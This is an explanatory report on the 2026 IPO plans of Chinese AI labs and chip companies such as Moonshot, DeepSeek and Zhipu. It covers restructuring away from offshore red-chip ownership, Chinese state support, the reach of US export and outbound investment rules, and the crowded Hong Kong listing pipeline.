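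Mainland investors can buy Hong Kong shares through Stock Connect, a trading link between the Hong Kong and mainland exchanges, using a mainland broker and paying in yuan. The link covers only shares on an approved list, and only once they are trading, so investors cannot use it to buy at the IPO price. In June, five months after Zhipu's IPO, analysts expected Stock Connect to bring the company new buyers, according to Asia Tech Review's *Infrastructure specialist StepFun is China’s next AI IPO contender*. By then Zhipu's share price had risen enormously. International investors can use the link to buy some Shanghai shares, again only after the IPO.

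A lab that lists in Hong Kong can reach international investors from the start and some mainland investors later. Listing in Shanghai gives it access to mainland investors from the first day.

### Why Moonshot had to rebuild itself

Many Chinese start-ups raised money through a company outside the mainland. In a red-chip structure, a holding company registered somewhere like the Cayman Islands owns the Chinese business, and investors buy shares in the holding company. China limits foreign ownership in some industries, so start-ups there often add a variable interest entity, or VIE, which lets the holding company control the Chinese business through contracts without owning it. Foreign funds liked these structures because offshore law gave them familiar rights. Alibaba and Tencent both went public this way.

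Chinese regulators tolerated overseas listings by red-chip companies for more than two decades. In January 2026 the CSRC began blocking some of them, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese companies rush to dismantle 'red-chip' structures*. Meta had just announced that it was buying Manus, an AI start-up whose team had moved from China to Singapore. The Chinese government later blocked the $2 billion deal. But a banker told ION Analytics that in 2025 the CSRC had already started asking companies to restructure, so the Manus deal probably led it to tighten an existing policy.

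The regulators' main reason seems to be control, since they can supervise a mainland company directly but have little power over a Cayman company that owns one. Lawyers and bankers also said regulators want to keep AI models and data under mainland ownership and slow the flow of capital out of China. Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026) adds that officials want to see how red-chip companies spend the money they raise.

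Accounts of how many companies the policy affected seem to conflict. The CSRC said it had told only a "small number" to dismantle their structures, according to Macau Daily Times' *Capital markets*. A Beijing lawyer quoted by the Financial Times estimated that 70 to 80 percent of companies applying to list overseas had received such a request. The lawyer's estimate cannot be right for all applicants, because most had no red-chip structure to dismantle. GMT8 Press' *In 2026, there were 186 companies listed* counted only about 27 red-chip companies among the 186 that applied in Hong Kong from January to mid-March. If the lawyer meant 70 to 80 percent of red-chip applicants, about 20 companies from that period would have received the request, which the CSRC could fairly call a small number.

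The CSRC did not ban red chips. Momenta, a self-driving company with a Cayman parent, won approval in June to list in Hong Kong (Qi, 2026, *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*). Lawyers told the Financial Times that a company could ask to keep its structure if it had a strong commercial reason, but that easier fundraising was not enough. Moonshot apparently had no such reason. Beijing had made clear that an exemption was unlikely, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*.

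#### What moved where

By April, Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and others had put more than $2.2 billion into Moonshot's offshore side. Only contracts connected these investors to Moonshot's business, which was in a separate mainland company. On paper, the founder, Yang Zhilin, owned almost 79 percent of that company, according to Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026).

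To dismantle a structure like this, a lab has to swap its investors' Cayman shares for matching stakes in the mainland company and end the contracts. An investor with 5 percent of the Cayman company should end up with about 5 percent of the mainland one. A founder who holds 79 percent of the mainland company on paper ends up with a smaller share as the investors receive theirs. The mainland company then converts into a joint-stock company, the legal form that can issue H-shares. StepFun's Shanghai company converted on April 3.

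Moonshot also had to renegotiate staff options and its investors' rights to sell or to demand their money back. Caixin estimated that a full restructuring would take six to twelve months, plus regulatory reviews. Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) reported that Moonshot emailed its shareholders in May to say it would begin restructuring. It applied to list less than four months later. It may have prepared much of the work before sending the email, or applied before finishing.

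#### What changes for foreign shareholders

Moonshot said foreign investors could remain through a planned joint venture, a company with both Chinese and foreign owners, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI plans IPO revamp*. They would then own part of a company under Chinese law, and China's currency rules may apply when they sell their shares and move the money out of China. A lawyer quoted by the Financial Times expected the biggest adjustment for venture funds backed by American university endowments, which had built their investment processes around offshore companies. US limits on investing in Chinese AI are a separate obstacle.

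Refusing to restructure could have been worse for everyone. Eugene Weng, a Shanghai lawyer, told the Financial Times that many companies had promised to buy back investors' shares if they failed to list by a set date. A company that kept its red-chip structure might be unable to go public and then have to find the money for those buybacks.

The offshore structure was a problem for labs with Chinese government investors. StepFun's backers include several state-linked funds. Caixin reported that these funds needed official approval to hold an investment outside the mainland, so moving StepFun's ownership back simplified their position.

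### Do national champions list on the mainland first?

Gordon's rule in Fortune is that national champions list on the mainland first and big internet companies list in Hong Kong. A national champion is a company that a government favors as its country's leader in an industry. The term is loose and there is no official list, so it is tempting to decide whether a company is a champion after seeing where it listed.

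CXMT and Unitree fit the pattern, and so does DeepSeek if it lists in Shanghai as planned. But all three also have more ordinary reasons to choose Shanghai. CXMT and Unitree are manufacturers with established sales. DeepSeek's money has come mostly from inside China, and it seems never to have had an offshore parent to dismantle.

Zhipu began preparing for a mainland IPO in April 2025 but switched to Hong Kong in December and listed there in January 2026. The rules and the timing explain the switch better than official favor does, since nothing suggests that Zhipu lost favor in those months. Shanghai's guideline for AI labs was still half a year away, and listing in Hong Kong was quick. But Zhipu might have qualified in Shanghai on its revenue, so the missing guideline may not be the only reason.

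The listings of AI chip designers are even stronger evidence against Gordon's idea. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in Shanghai in December 2025. Biren and Iluvatar listed in Hong Kong a few weeks later, although Biren had also begun preparing for a mainland IPO. All four make processors that China wants as replacements for Nvidia's, so it is hard to see why only two of them would be champions.

By June, Zhipu and MiniMax were both exploring second listings. Official policy had turned in their favor. In August, Wu promised to support Hong Kong-listed companies that wanted to sell shares on the mainland, according to Caixin's *China Backs Hong Kong Firms for Mainland Listings* (2026). MiniMax earns most of its revenue from consumers, and its choice to list first in Hong Kong fits Gordon's description of an internet company, but its interest in Shanghai does not. Its listed parent is a Cayman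 company, which complicates a Shanghai listing but doesn't rule it out, since the chipmaker SMIC, also a Cayman company, joined Shanghai's STAR Market in 2020.

Many companies list on the mainland first. In the first half of 2026, 24 companies that already had mainland-listed A-shares listed in Hong Kong, raising HK$121.7 billion, more than half of the total raised there. They included Muyuan, a pig farming company, and Eastroc, an energy drink maker, whose IPOs were among Hong Kong's largest in that period.

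In September, days after Moonshot applied to list in Hong Kong, reports emerged that it was considering Shanghai as well. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed this to the lab's need for cash and worries about Hong Kong's crowded queue. Moonshot had restructured as a mainland joint-stock company to list in Hong Kong, which also made a Shanghai listing more practical because such a company can apply to either exchange.

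A company's legal home, its existing investors and the exchange most likely to admit it soon predict where it lists better than its standing with the government does. A Shanghai listing by DeepSeek would fit both explanations, so Moonshot's choice will be more informative. If a lab that officials plainly value lists in Hong Kong first, it will be another exception to Gordon's rule.

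## State support and US restrictions

The Chinese government decides which companies may go public, and in 2026 it favored chip and AI companies. The US government limits the chips these companies can buy and the private investments Americans can make in them, but it still lets Americans buy shares in most of them once they are listed. Some critics consider this a gap, and their main example has become Moonshot's plan to raise billions of dollars with the help of Western banks.

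### China's support for listings

Chinese officials want the country to make its own advanced chips and AI models so that it depends less on American suppliers, a goal they call technological self-reliance. A chip factory costs billions of dollars before it sells anything, and an IPO lets a company raise part of that money from public investors. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst interviewed for Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies speed up IPOs in 2026* (2026), called IPOs an ideal way to finance such an industry and said official support for them helped keep industrial capital in China.

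Wu Qing, chairman of China's securities regulator, said in a speech in Shanghai on June 17 that the STAR Market would welcome developers of large AI models and more companies in quantum technology, biomanufacturing and robotics. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, presented the policy as a way to strengthen self-reliance. Officials therefore choose industries for both national and financial reasons, and investors bear any losses on the shares.

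Several chip companies won IPO approval in June. On June 15 the AI chip designer Enflame and the chip manufacturer CanSemi passed their IPO reviews, and together they hoped to raise 13.5 billion yuan (about $2 billion). Two weeks later the exchange approved InnoGrit, which designs chips for data storage, and accepted an application from XPHOR, which makes optical chips for data centers. These approvals do not prove that each company waited less than it would have before. The best evidence of faster treatment is still a single case, Unitree's unusually quick review.

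#### How much technology companies raised

The support followed a slump in mainland technology IPOs. Technology companies raised $15.7 billion in mainland IPOs in 2023, but $2.7 billion in 2024 and $3.6 billion in 2025, according to London Stock Exchange Group data in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI, chip firms are driving an onshore IPO rebound* (2026). Chinese technology companies raised $6.6 billion in Hong Kong in 2025. The mainland total for 2026 had reached $3.1 billion by June 18, more than five times that of the same period a year earlier.

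Most of the year's money came in July and August. CXMT had planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.3 billion) but raised more than $8 billion in July, and Unitree's August IPO raised about $0.9 billion. Adding these to the June figure gives at least $12 billion, more than three times the total for 2025 but less than in 2023. About two-thirds of it went to CXMT, so the total is a poor measure of public demand for shares in AI labs.

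Nearly 50 technology companies had applied to list in Shanghai and Shenzhen by late June. They sought a total of at least 126.1 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion), including CXMT's planned offering. Zhipu hoped to raise 15 billion yuan on the STAR Market, nearly four times what it had raised in Hong Kong in January.

#### The state as a shareholder

The government also invests in some of these companies, including StepFun and, on a very small scale, DeepSeek. Li He, a lawyer at Davis Polk, told Reuters that the new IPOs gave private equity and venture capital funds exits they had long been waiting for. State funds can also sell their shares in one company and invest the money in the next. As a part owner, the government has some reason to want these IPOs to succeed, and its approval of an IPO does not mean that the price is fair for retail investors.

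### What each US measure reaches

#### Chip export controls

The US Commerce Department requires a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. It defines these chips by their performance, so manufacturers can sell weaker ones more freely. The controls also cover some chipmaking equipment. They apply to goods and technology, and do not stop anyone from buying shares in a Chinese lab.

The effect of the controls depends on how willing the US government is to grant licenses and pursue violations. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) describes the Trump administration's approach to technology controls as having been largely laissez-faire. Investors therefore cannot tell from the written rules alone how many chips a lab will be able to get.

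The controls have probably helped Chinese chip designers raise money, because Chinese customers need replacements for American chips. Biren raised HK$5.58 billion (about $717 million) in its IPO, and Reuters' *China AI chip firm Biren raises US$717mil in Hong Kong IPO* linked the sale to China's search for domestic alternatives. Tighter controls can therefore help chipmakers' shares even when they hurt those of the labs.

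#### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025. Suppliers need a license to provide listed companies with US goods, software or technology. The requirement covers many ordinary products as well as the best chips.

Being on the list does not make a company's shares illegal to own. Zhipu sold HK$4.35 billion of shares in Hong Kong a year after it was added. But being on the list does make private investment harder, because a separate Treasury rule bans Americans from some deals that they could make and report if the company were not on it.

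#### The rule on American investment

The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) took effect on January 2, 2025, and is still in force. It applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to American companies, and to anyone in the United States. These investors must report some private investments in Chinese AI and chip companies and may not make others.

The rule requires investors to report a deal if the company develops an AI model trained with more than 10^23 calculations (a 1 followed by 23 zeros). It bars them from investing if the model took more than 10^25 calculations, or if it is for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. The limit is lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

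A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply the number of parameters active for each token by the number of tokens, and then by six. DeepSeek said that its V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is 33 times the reporting threshold but only a third of the ban threshold. At the end of 2024, a leading Chinese lab could therefore be under the ban threshold because it trained its models efficiently. A lab with a model as large as Kimi K3 is more likely to be over it.

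The rule also bans private investment in companies that make DRAM with features of 18 nanometers or less, a limit that matters for CXMT. Investors must report deals with developers of AI meant to control robots, which matters for Unitree.

#### Why listed shares are different

All these restrictions have an exception for shares that trade on an exchange in any country. An American may buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong even though the company is on the Entity List. The exception covers only buyers with the ordinary rights of a small shareholder, so someone who gains the right to appoint a director loses it.

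According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), Treasury has concentrated on investments likely to bring a company "intangible benefits" as well as capital. A venture fund may introduce a young lab to customers and help it hire managers. A person who buys a hundred shares through a broker provides neither kind of help, and the lab receives no money from the purchase if the seller is another investor.

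An IPO is a harder case because the company receives the money. In December 2025 Treasury issued guidance on when new shares count as publicly traded. Sidley's *Treasury Clarifies Outbound Investment Regulations with New FAQs on Publicly Traded Securities* (2026) explains that the exception for publicly traded securities applies if the company has listed by the date the investor receives the shares. This holds even if the investor agreed to buy them earlier, which helps American cornerstone investors. Simpson Thacher's *New Treasury Guidance Clarifies Publicly Traded Securities Exception to Outbound Rule* (2026) likewise concludes that the exception covers IPO subscriptions.

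Banks can also run an IPO without breaking the rule as long as they do not acquire a stake that it covers. Freshfields' *New Outbound Investment Legislation and FAQs* (2026) adds that the COINS Act, passed in December 2025, exempts shares that banks hold temporarily while managing a sale. The act depends on new Treasury regulations, so the 2024 rule applies until Treasury finishes them.

#### The proposed replacement

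On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed a stricter rule that would ban private investment in any Chinese developer of a "super intelligence system," the proposal's term for AI following an executive order by President Trump. The rule would remove the current computing limits and the option of making an AI deal and simply reporting it, according to Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*. Rhodium Group reads the proposal as also covering humanoid robots and anything else that runs on an AI model.

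But the proposal would still exclude stock purchases and apply only to investments above $50,000, according to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Comments are due by December 7, and the law requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. If Moonshot lists early in 2027, the old rule may still apply.

Enforcement has been modest so far. Treasury received about 100 reports of investments in roughly the program's first 21 months, according to U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). In July 2026 it fined an American company $200,000 over a subsidiary's unreported $92,500 investment in a Chinese AI and robotics company. Treasury can also make investors sell stakes they bought illegally.

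#### The accusation of copying

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab might ask an American model millions of questions and train its own model to give similar answers.

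Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

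The accusation did not by itself stop anyone from supplying the companies or buying their shares, but it could give officials a reason to add more of the companies to the Entity List.

#### The measures that can reach listed shares

Treasury keeps another list of companies it links to China's military or surveillance industries, and bars Americans from buying their listed shares. In December 2021 it added SenseTime, a facial recognition company that was about to complete its Hong Kong IPO. SenseTime postponed the IPO and went ahead later that month without American buyers.

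The COINS Act also authorizes sanctions on share purchases. Freshfields expects many technology companies to fall outside these sanctions, which apply to businesses with a significant role in defense or surveillance. A lab that mostly sells chatbot subscriptions would be an unlikely target unless officials found that it had such a role.

| Measure | What it restricts | Can Americans buy listed shares? |
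|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Sales of powerful chips and some chipmaking equipment to China | Yes |
| Entity List | Supplies of US goods and technology to named companies, including Zhipu | Yes |
| Investment rule in force | Private investments in some Chinese AI and chip companies | Yes, with ordinary shareholder rights |
| Proposed investment rule | Private investments in any Chinese AI developer, among others | Yes, as proposed |
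| Treasury's military and surveillance list | Purchases of named companies' listed shares | No |
| Distillation accusation | Nothing directly | Yes |

### Do the controls leave capital free?

Bloomberg reported on September 4 that Moonshot was considering raising up to $5 billion in Hong Kong and had added Bank of America to a group of banks that already included Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and China International Capital. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, cautioned that reports a day earlier had put the figure closer to $3 billion and that Moonshot had not announced the amount or the banks.

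Constantin argued that Washington had restricted chips but had "never touched" capital. Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips despite the controls, and Western banks were preparing to help it raise money for its next models. On this view, the United States is trying to slow Chinese labs while its banks collect fees for financing them.

US rules delay American investment in Chinese AI labs more than they prevent it, because they restrict private deals but not purchases at an IPO. An American fund that wanted to join Moonshot's pre-IPO round in August had to check whether the law allowed the investment and, if it did, report it. The same fund could buy shares at the IPO without doing either. Americans who had already invested in Moonshot may also face restrictions. The lab offered to keep foreign shareholders through a joint venture, and the rules expressly cover Americans who enter joint ventures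 with Chinese companies to develop AI.

US chip controls make extra cash less useful to Moonshot, because even with $5 billion in the bank it could not order Nvidia's best processors. It could still use the money to buy Chinese chips, build data centers and pay researchers enough to stay. It could also look for computers to rent abroad.

A bigger weakness in the argument for closing the gap is that Moonshot may not need American buyers. Chinese investors invested about $15 billion in DeepSeek in October, three times the highest reported target for Moonshot's IPO. Without American buyers, Moonshot might have to accept a lower price or offer other investors better terms, but it could probably still raise a large sum.

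Officials and analysts in Washington disagree about whether money alone is dangerous. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can." If so, an exception for IPO shares is hard to defend, because a company can buy the same computers with money from stock market investors as with money from a venture fund. The Congressional Research Service has asked whether exceptions for passive investors might let Americans contribute to Chinese technology with military uses. Treasury's October proposal still kept the exception for stocks.

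### What this means for a shareholder

A company going public in Hong Kong has to describe the main threats to its business in the "risk factors" section of its prospectus. Moonshot's prospectus is still confidential, so investors can judge its risks only from the rules and the accusation.

The most direct danger is to Moonshot's business. If the Commerce Department added the lab to the Entity List, Moonshot could lose suppliers and have to pay more for substitutes. The distillation accusation may also make Microsoft, Amazon and Google warier of hosting K3 on their cloud services. Either would hurt shareholders in Shanghai or Hong Kong as much as those in New York.

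Sanctions could lower a lab's share price even if its business were unaffected. If the US Treasury barred Americans from buying the shares, there would be fewer possible buyers, and American funds might rush to sell. Most mainland retail investors are not subject to the US rules, but those who held the shares would still lose money if the price fell.

Chinese policy can change too. Technology companies raised 83 percent less on the mainland in 2024 than in 2023, and a lab that expected to raise more money in Shanghai could be unable to do so when it needed the money. Official support makes it easier for a company to list, but it does not oblige the government to rescue shareholders if the company fails.

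## Which companies are waiting to list

Bankers call the companies on their way to the stock market a pipeline. A company enters it when somebody first reports a plan to list and leaves it on the first day of trading. The evidence that a listing will happen gets better at each of seven stages:

1. Reported intention: a founder or an unnamed source says the company wants to list.
2. Bank hired: the company has started to pay for the work.
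3. Confidential filing: the Hong Kong exchange has an application that outsiders cannot read.
4. Public filing: anyone can read the accounts.
5. Approval: the exchange and the regulator allow the sale.
6. Pricing: investors place orders and the company fixes the price.
7. Trading: the shares change hands on the exchange.

Most companies that had applied to list in Hong Kong were not yet trading by the end of September 2026. The exchange handled 879 applications in the first nine months of the year, of which 501 were new and 378 were left over from 2025, according to 金融界's *月之暗面冲刺港股，智谱、MiniMax深度回调，大模型的“稀缺性溢价”还能撑多久？* (2026). Only 118 of them, about 13 percent, had led to a listing. Many of the others were still waiting, so the eventual success rate may be higher, but an application does not mean that a company has a listing date.

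An application to list in Hong Kong lapses after six months, and the company then has to apply again. The battery maker Sunwoda let two applications lapse and gave up in October 2026, according to 钛媒体's *港股IPO大撤单*.

### Moonshot's changing dates and sums

Moonshot is the furthest along of the labs that have not yet listed. It reportedly filed confidentially in Hong Kong in early September, and by October it was aiming to start trading in the first quarter of 2027. If that filing date is right, the application will lapse in early March, so Moonshot could meet its target without filing again.

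Nearly everything known about Moonshot's listing plan comes from unnamed people, and their conflicting accounts give some idea of how far to trust them. On August 3, news outlets reported that Moonshot would file that month and might raise about $3 billion. 李 (2026) reported in *月之暗面最早于本月提交香港IPO申请？* that a person familiar with the matter had told a Chinese newspaper this was untrue. TechNode later attributed the denial to Moonshot itself. But Moonshot reportedly filed in the week beginning Monday, August 31, so the rumor was wrong by a few days at most. The denial may have been accurate in some narrow sense, for instance if the lab had not yet settled on a month, but it was more misleading than the rumor.

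In an early report, *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*, 杨 (2026) relayed a claim by the Chinese outlet IPO早知道 that Moonshot would file by September 30 and list at the end of 2026 or in the first quarter of 2027. The article also summarized a Financial Times report in which two sources expected the listing to wait until 2027, while another thought it could come sooner if Moonshot settled its problems with regulators.

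The sources have been less reliable about the listing date. On September 4, market reports said Moonshot would list before the end of the year, according to 金融界's *月之暗面据悉计划今年在香港进行IPO 寻求募资至多50亿美元* (2026). A month later, Bloomberg's sources said it would list in the first quarter of 2027. January's AI listings took about three weeks from hearing to trading. At that pace, Moonshot would have had to pass its hearing by about December 10 to trade in 2026, and it had not published a prospectus by early December.

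The slip still fits Bloomberg's July report, which gave six months as the earliest date.

The reported sums are easier to reconcile than the dates, because "up to" $5 billion could include $3 billion. At a valuation of $50 billion, Moonshot would sell roughly 6 percent of the company to raise $3 billion, or 10 percent to raise $5 billion. It does not have to settle on an amount until it prices the IPO, and the sources may have seen different drafts of the plan.

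The sources were more accurate about steps that Moonshot had taken or was about to take than about outcomes that depended on regulators and the market. That judgment is tentative, because the September filing has been reported but not confirmed, and Moonshot said it had nothing to disclose. The best official evidence of a listing plan is a change in the company register on July 29, ten days after Bloomberg reported the plan. Moonshot became a joint-stock company, the form it needs to sell H-shares, and Yang Zhilin became its chairman. The change would have been unusual if Moonshot had no plan to list.

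Named sources are not always a better guide to listing plans than unnamed ones. In late 2025, Yang told staff in an internal letter that Moonshot was in no hurry to list, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面，挤进决赛圈*. He presumably meant it, but the lab seems to have filed within a year. Moonshot's possible second listing in Shanghai is only a reported intention so far. If it goes ahead, the regulator's public register of companies in pre-listing preparation should show it.

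### DeepSeek has further to go

Reuters reported on September 9 that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a Chinese investment bank, to prepare an IPO on the STAR Market. The report cited two people familiar with the matter, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). They said DeepSeek wanted to begin the process in 2026 but had not decided when to sell shares, how many to sell or at what valuation.

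The same day, a Chinese newspaper's source confirmed CITIC's appointment as DeepSeek's bank. The source said CITIC had started due diligence, examining DeepSeek's business and accounts, but supervised preparation had not officially begun because the two companies had not signed a formal agreement, as 金融界 reported.

DeepSeek could not file until its financial statements were ready, and it planned to finish them by the end of December, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. The filing could therefore slip into early 2027. But by October, some Chinese reports said the listing itself would be complete by early 2027, before the second quarter, which Gordon had given as the earliest date.

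DeepSeek looks very unlikely to list in early 2027. CXMT and Unitree each took about a year to go from the start of supervised preparation to an IPO. If DeepSeek started in December 2026 and moved at that pace, it would list around the end of 2027. To list in the second quarter, it would have to finish in about half the time. Regulators may want to speed up the process to make DeepSeek a showcase, but the listing could also slip past 2027. DeepSeek has reportedly just raised $15 billion, so it can afford to wait.

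### The other labs

Zhipu and MiniMax, which already trade in Hong Kong, both announced plans around June 1 for second listings in Shanghai. The evidence for these plans is stronger than for DeepSeek's, because listed companies are accountable to their exchange for what they announce.

Both labs' shares have fallen a long way since then, so a second listing would dilute their existing shareholders more. Zhipu wanted to raise 15 billion yuan, or about HK$17 billion. At its peak on June 22, the company was worth about HK$1.27 trillion, and it could have raised that sum by issuing new shares worth around 1.4 percent of its value. On October 8 it was worth about HK$314 billion, and it would have had to issue about 5.5 percent. Mainland investors might pay more for the shares than Hong Kong investors, but Zhipu can hardly count on that.

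StepFun has prepared for a Hong Kong IPO but has not publicly applied for one. It finished dismantling its offshore structure in April and raised almost $2.5 billion privately in May. It may have filed confidentially.

Kling AI, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou, emerged as a candidate in October. It has reportedly chosen China International Capital, Goldman Sachs and UBS to manage a Hong Kong IPO of at least $1 billion, and plans to file in the first quarter of 2027. The founders of two smaller labs have spoken more openly about their plans. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI said in July that his company would aim to list in Hong Kong in 2027 and was taking apart its offshore structure. Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan said in January that his lab was not preparing to list but might start in 2027.

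### Chip and robot companies

Of the companies that were preparing to list in July, CXMT and Unitree have since listed, and the AI chip designer Enflame has taken orders from investors. The search company Baidu announced in January that its AI chip business, Kunlunxin, had filed confidentially in Hong Kong. Other candidates included Yangtze Memory, or YMTC, which makes the flash memory that stores data in phones and servers. The robot makers AGIBOT and Deep Robotics also hoped to list, as did GigaAI, which develops AI models for robots.

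Smaller chip companies kept coming to market in the autumn. ESWIN Computing, a chip designer, listed in Hong Kong in October, and Denglin, which designs AI processors, was due to follow in November. Robot companies had mixed results. On November 4, only five of Hong Kong's latest 20 listings were trading at or above their IPO price, according to 钛媒体. At least two of the five were robot companies, Direct Drive Tech and the service-robot maker 优地机器人. But Weiyi Zhizao, which makes industrial robots, called off its listing three days before it was due to start trading.

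| Company | Latest known stage | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Confidential filing in Hong Kong, trading planned for early 2027 | Early September | TechNode, 金融界 |
| DeepSeek | Bank hired for the STAR Market | September 9 | TechNode |
| Zhipu | Trading in Hong Kong, second listing in Shanghai announced | Around June 1 | Company announcement |
| MiniMax | Trading in Hong Kong, second listing in Shanghai announced | Around June 1 | Company announcement |
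| StepFun | Restructured for Hong Kong, no known filing | April | 金融界 |
| Kling AI | Banks chosen for Hong Kong | October 6 | 金融界 |
| 01.AI | Intention to list in Hong Kong in 2027 | July | 金融界 |
| Baichuan | Possible start of preparations in 2027 | January | 金融界 |
| Kunlunxin | Confidential filing in Hong Kong | January | Baidu |
| Yangtze Memory | Intention to list | May | Caixin Global |
| Weiyi Zhizao | Hong Kong IPO postponed after taking orders | October 25 | 钛媒体 |
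| Unitree | Trading in Shanghai | August | Gordon |
| CXMT | Trading in Shanghai | July 27 | People's Daily |

### Does each new listing make the next one harder?

A common worry about a long pipeline is that the companies in it compete for the limited cash investors have for new shares. If more companies sell shares at once, some have to accept lower prices, or their shares fall soon after trading starts. On this argument, companies later in line would see this and wait, so a rush of AI listings would eventually stop.

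Companies in Hong Kong can usually choose when to sell shares, but on the mainland the regulator has more control over the timing. Companies waiting to list in Shanghai may therefore be waiting for officials as much as for buyers. Mainland exchanges had 137 IPOs in the first eleven months of 2026, which raised 215.7 billion yuan, more than double the total for the same period of 2025. But only five companies listed in November, according to 中金在线's *11月IPO“控速* (2026), whose headline describes the slowdown as "speed control".

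#### A record year that slowed sharply

In the first eleven months of 2026, 130 companies listed in Hong Kong and raised HK$410.3 billion (about $53 billion). The amount raised was 57 percent more than in the same months of 2025 and almost nine times the total for all of 2023, according to 东方财富网's *前11个月香港新上市公司共130家、募资4102.86亿港元 同比分别增加39.8%和57.3%* (2026).

Almost all of the money came in before October. A Hong Kong official gave a total of HK$403.9 billion for the first ten months, as reported in 中金在线's *香港财库局陈浩濂：今年首10个月共121只新股在港上市 集资总额同比上升超80%* (2026). Subtracting one running total from the next gives the figures for October and November:

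| Period in 2026 | New listings | Money raised | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | 118 | HK$388.0 billion | HK$3.3 billion |
| October | 3 | About HK$15.9 billion | HK$5.3 billion |
| November | 9 | About HK$6.4 billion | HK$0.7 billion |

In mid-November, 东方财富网's *今年前10个月，香港IPO融资额超4000亿港元* (2026) suggested that Hong Kong might beat its 2010 record of about HK$450 billion if the pace held. The pace then slowed, and companies would have to raise another HK$40 billion in December to beat the record, about six times as much as in November. Forecasters cited in 钛媒体's *港股IPO全年募资料超4300亿港元，“A+H”与科技企业成主力* (2026) expected a total above HK$430 billion for the year, which would also require a much better month than November.

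#### The queue

At the end of 2025 the exchange had 345 active applications, according to Wu and Singh (2026). KPMG counted more than 500 in late June 2026, and CITIC Securities counted 386 on October 10. By late November, 343 companies had applications in process and another 12 had approval and were waiting to list. KPMG's count included confidential applications, which the other counts may have left out, so the queue probably shrank by less than the difference between them. Deloitte estimated that clearing the queue would take three to four years at the 2026 pace.

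New applicants became scarce too. The exchange received 141 first-time applications in the first quarter, but 钛媒体 could find none from an ordinary company between September 29 and November 9. Part of this gap is seasonal, since a similar one lasted 28 days in the autumn of 2024. Some companies may also have applied confidentially, which any new applicant has been able to do since July 24. But first-time applicants kept filing publicly for two months after that rule changed, so it does not explain why they suddenly stopped.

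#### Companies that stopped at the last step

Five companies postponed Hong Kong IPOs between September and early November, after winning approval or even taking orders for shares. They were a financial software company, a waste-treatment company, a tourism business, a drug developer and Weiyi Zhizao, the robot maker. All blamed market conditions. Nearly 20 companies with mainland-listed shares had also dropped plans during the year to list themselves or a subsidiary in Hong Kong.

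A tourism business that runs boat trips on Slender West Lake in Yangzhou had to stop its Hong Kong IPO because institutions did not order enough of the larger portion reserved for them. Small investors ordered 3,064 times as many shares as the company had set aside for them, but this could not make up for the shortfall, since retail investors usually get only a small part of a Hong Kong IPO at the start.

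Weiyi Zhizao's failure seems to have had more to do with competition for money. It took orders the same week as Dongshan Precision, a much larger and better-known electronics manufacturer. Dongshan signed up 20 cornerstone investors, who promised $680 million, while Weiyi Zhizao found only one, for about HK$15.7 million ($2 million). The funds might have turned Weiyi Zhizao down anyway. Even Dongshan had to price its shares about 7.5 percent below the top of its range, and they fell on the first day of trading.

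Waiting does not always help. The healthcare business of the medicine maker Tong Ren Tang postponed its IPO in March, when it was asking HK$7.30 to HK$8.30 a share. It sold the shares that summer at HK$5.50, and they fell 39 percent on July 7, their first day of trading.

#### Too many shares or too few buyers?

These cases show that companies wait when prices are low, but not that new listings pushed prices down. If extra supply were the main cause, new shares should have done worst in the months with the most listings and recovered when fewer companies listed.

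According to monthly counts in HKEX's *Stock Admission Statistics*, 46 companies listed ordinary shares in the second quarter and 30 in the third, including only four in August. Results got worse even though there were fewer listings. CITIC analysts found that 45.2 percent of new listings fell below their IPO price in the third quarter, compared with 21.9 percent for the year as a whole. Only three companies listed in October, and the shares of all three fell on their first day.

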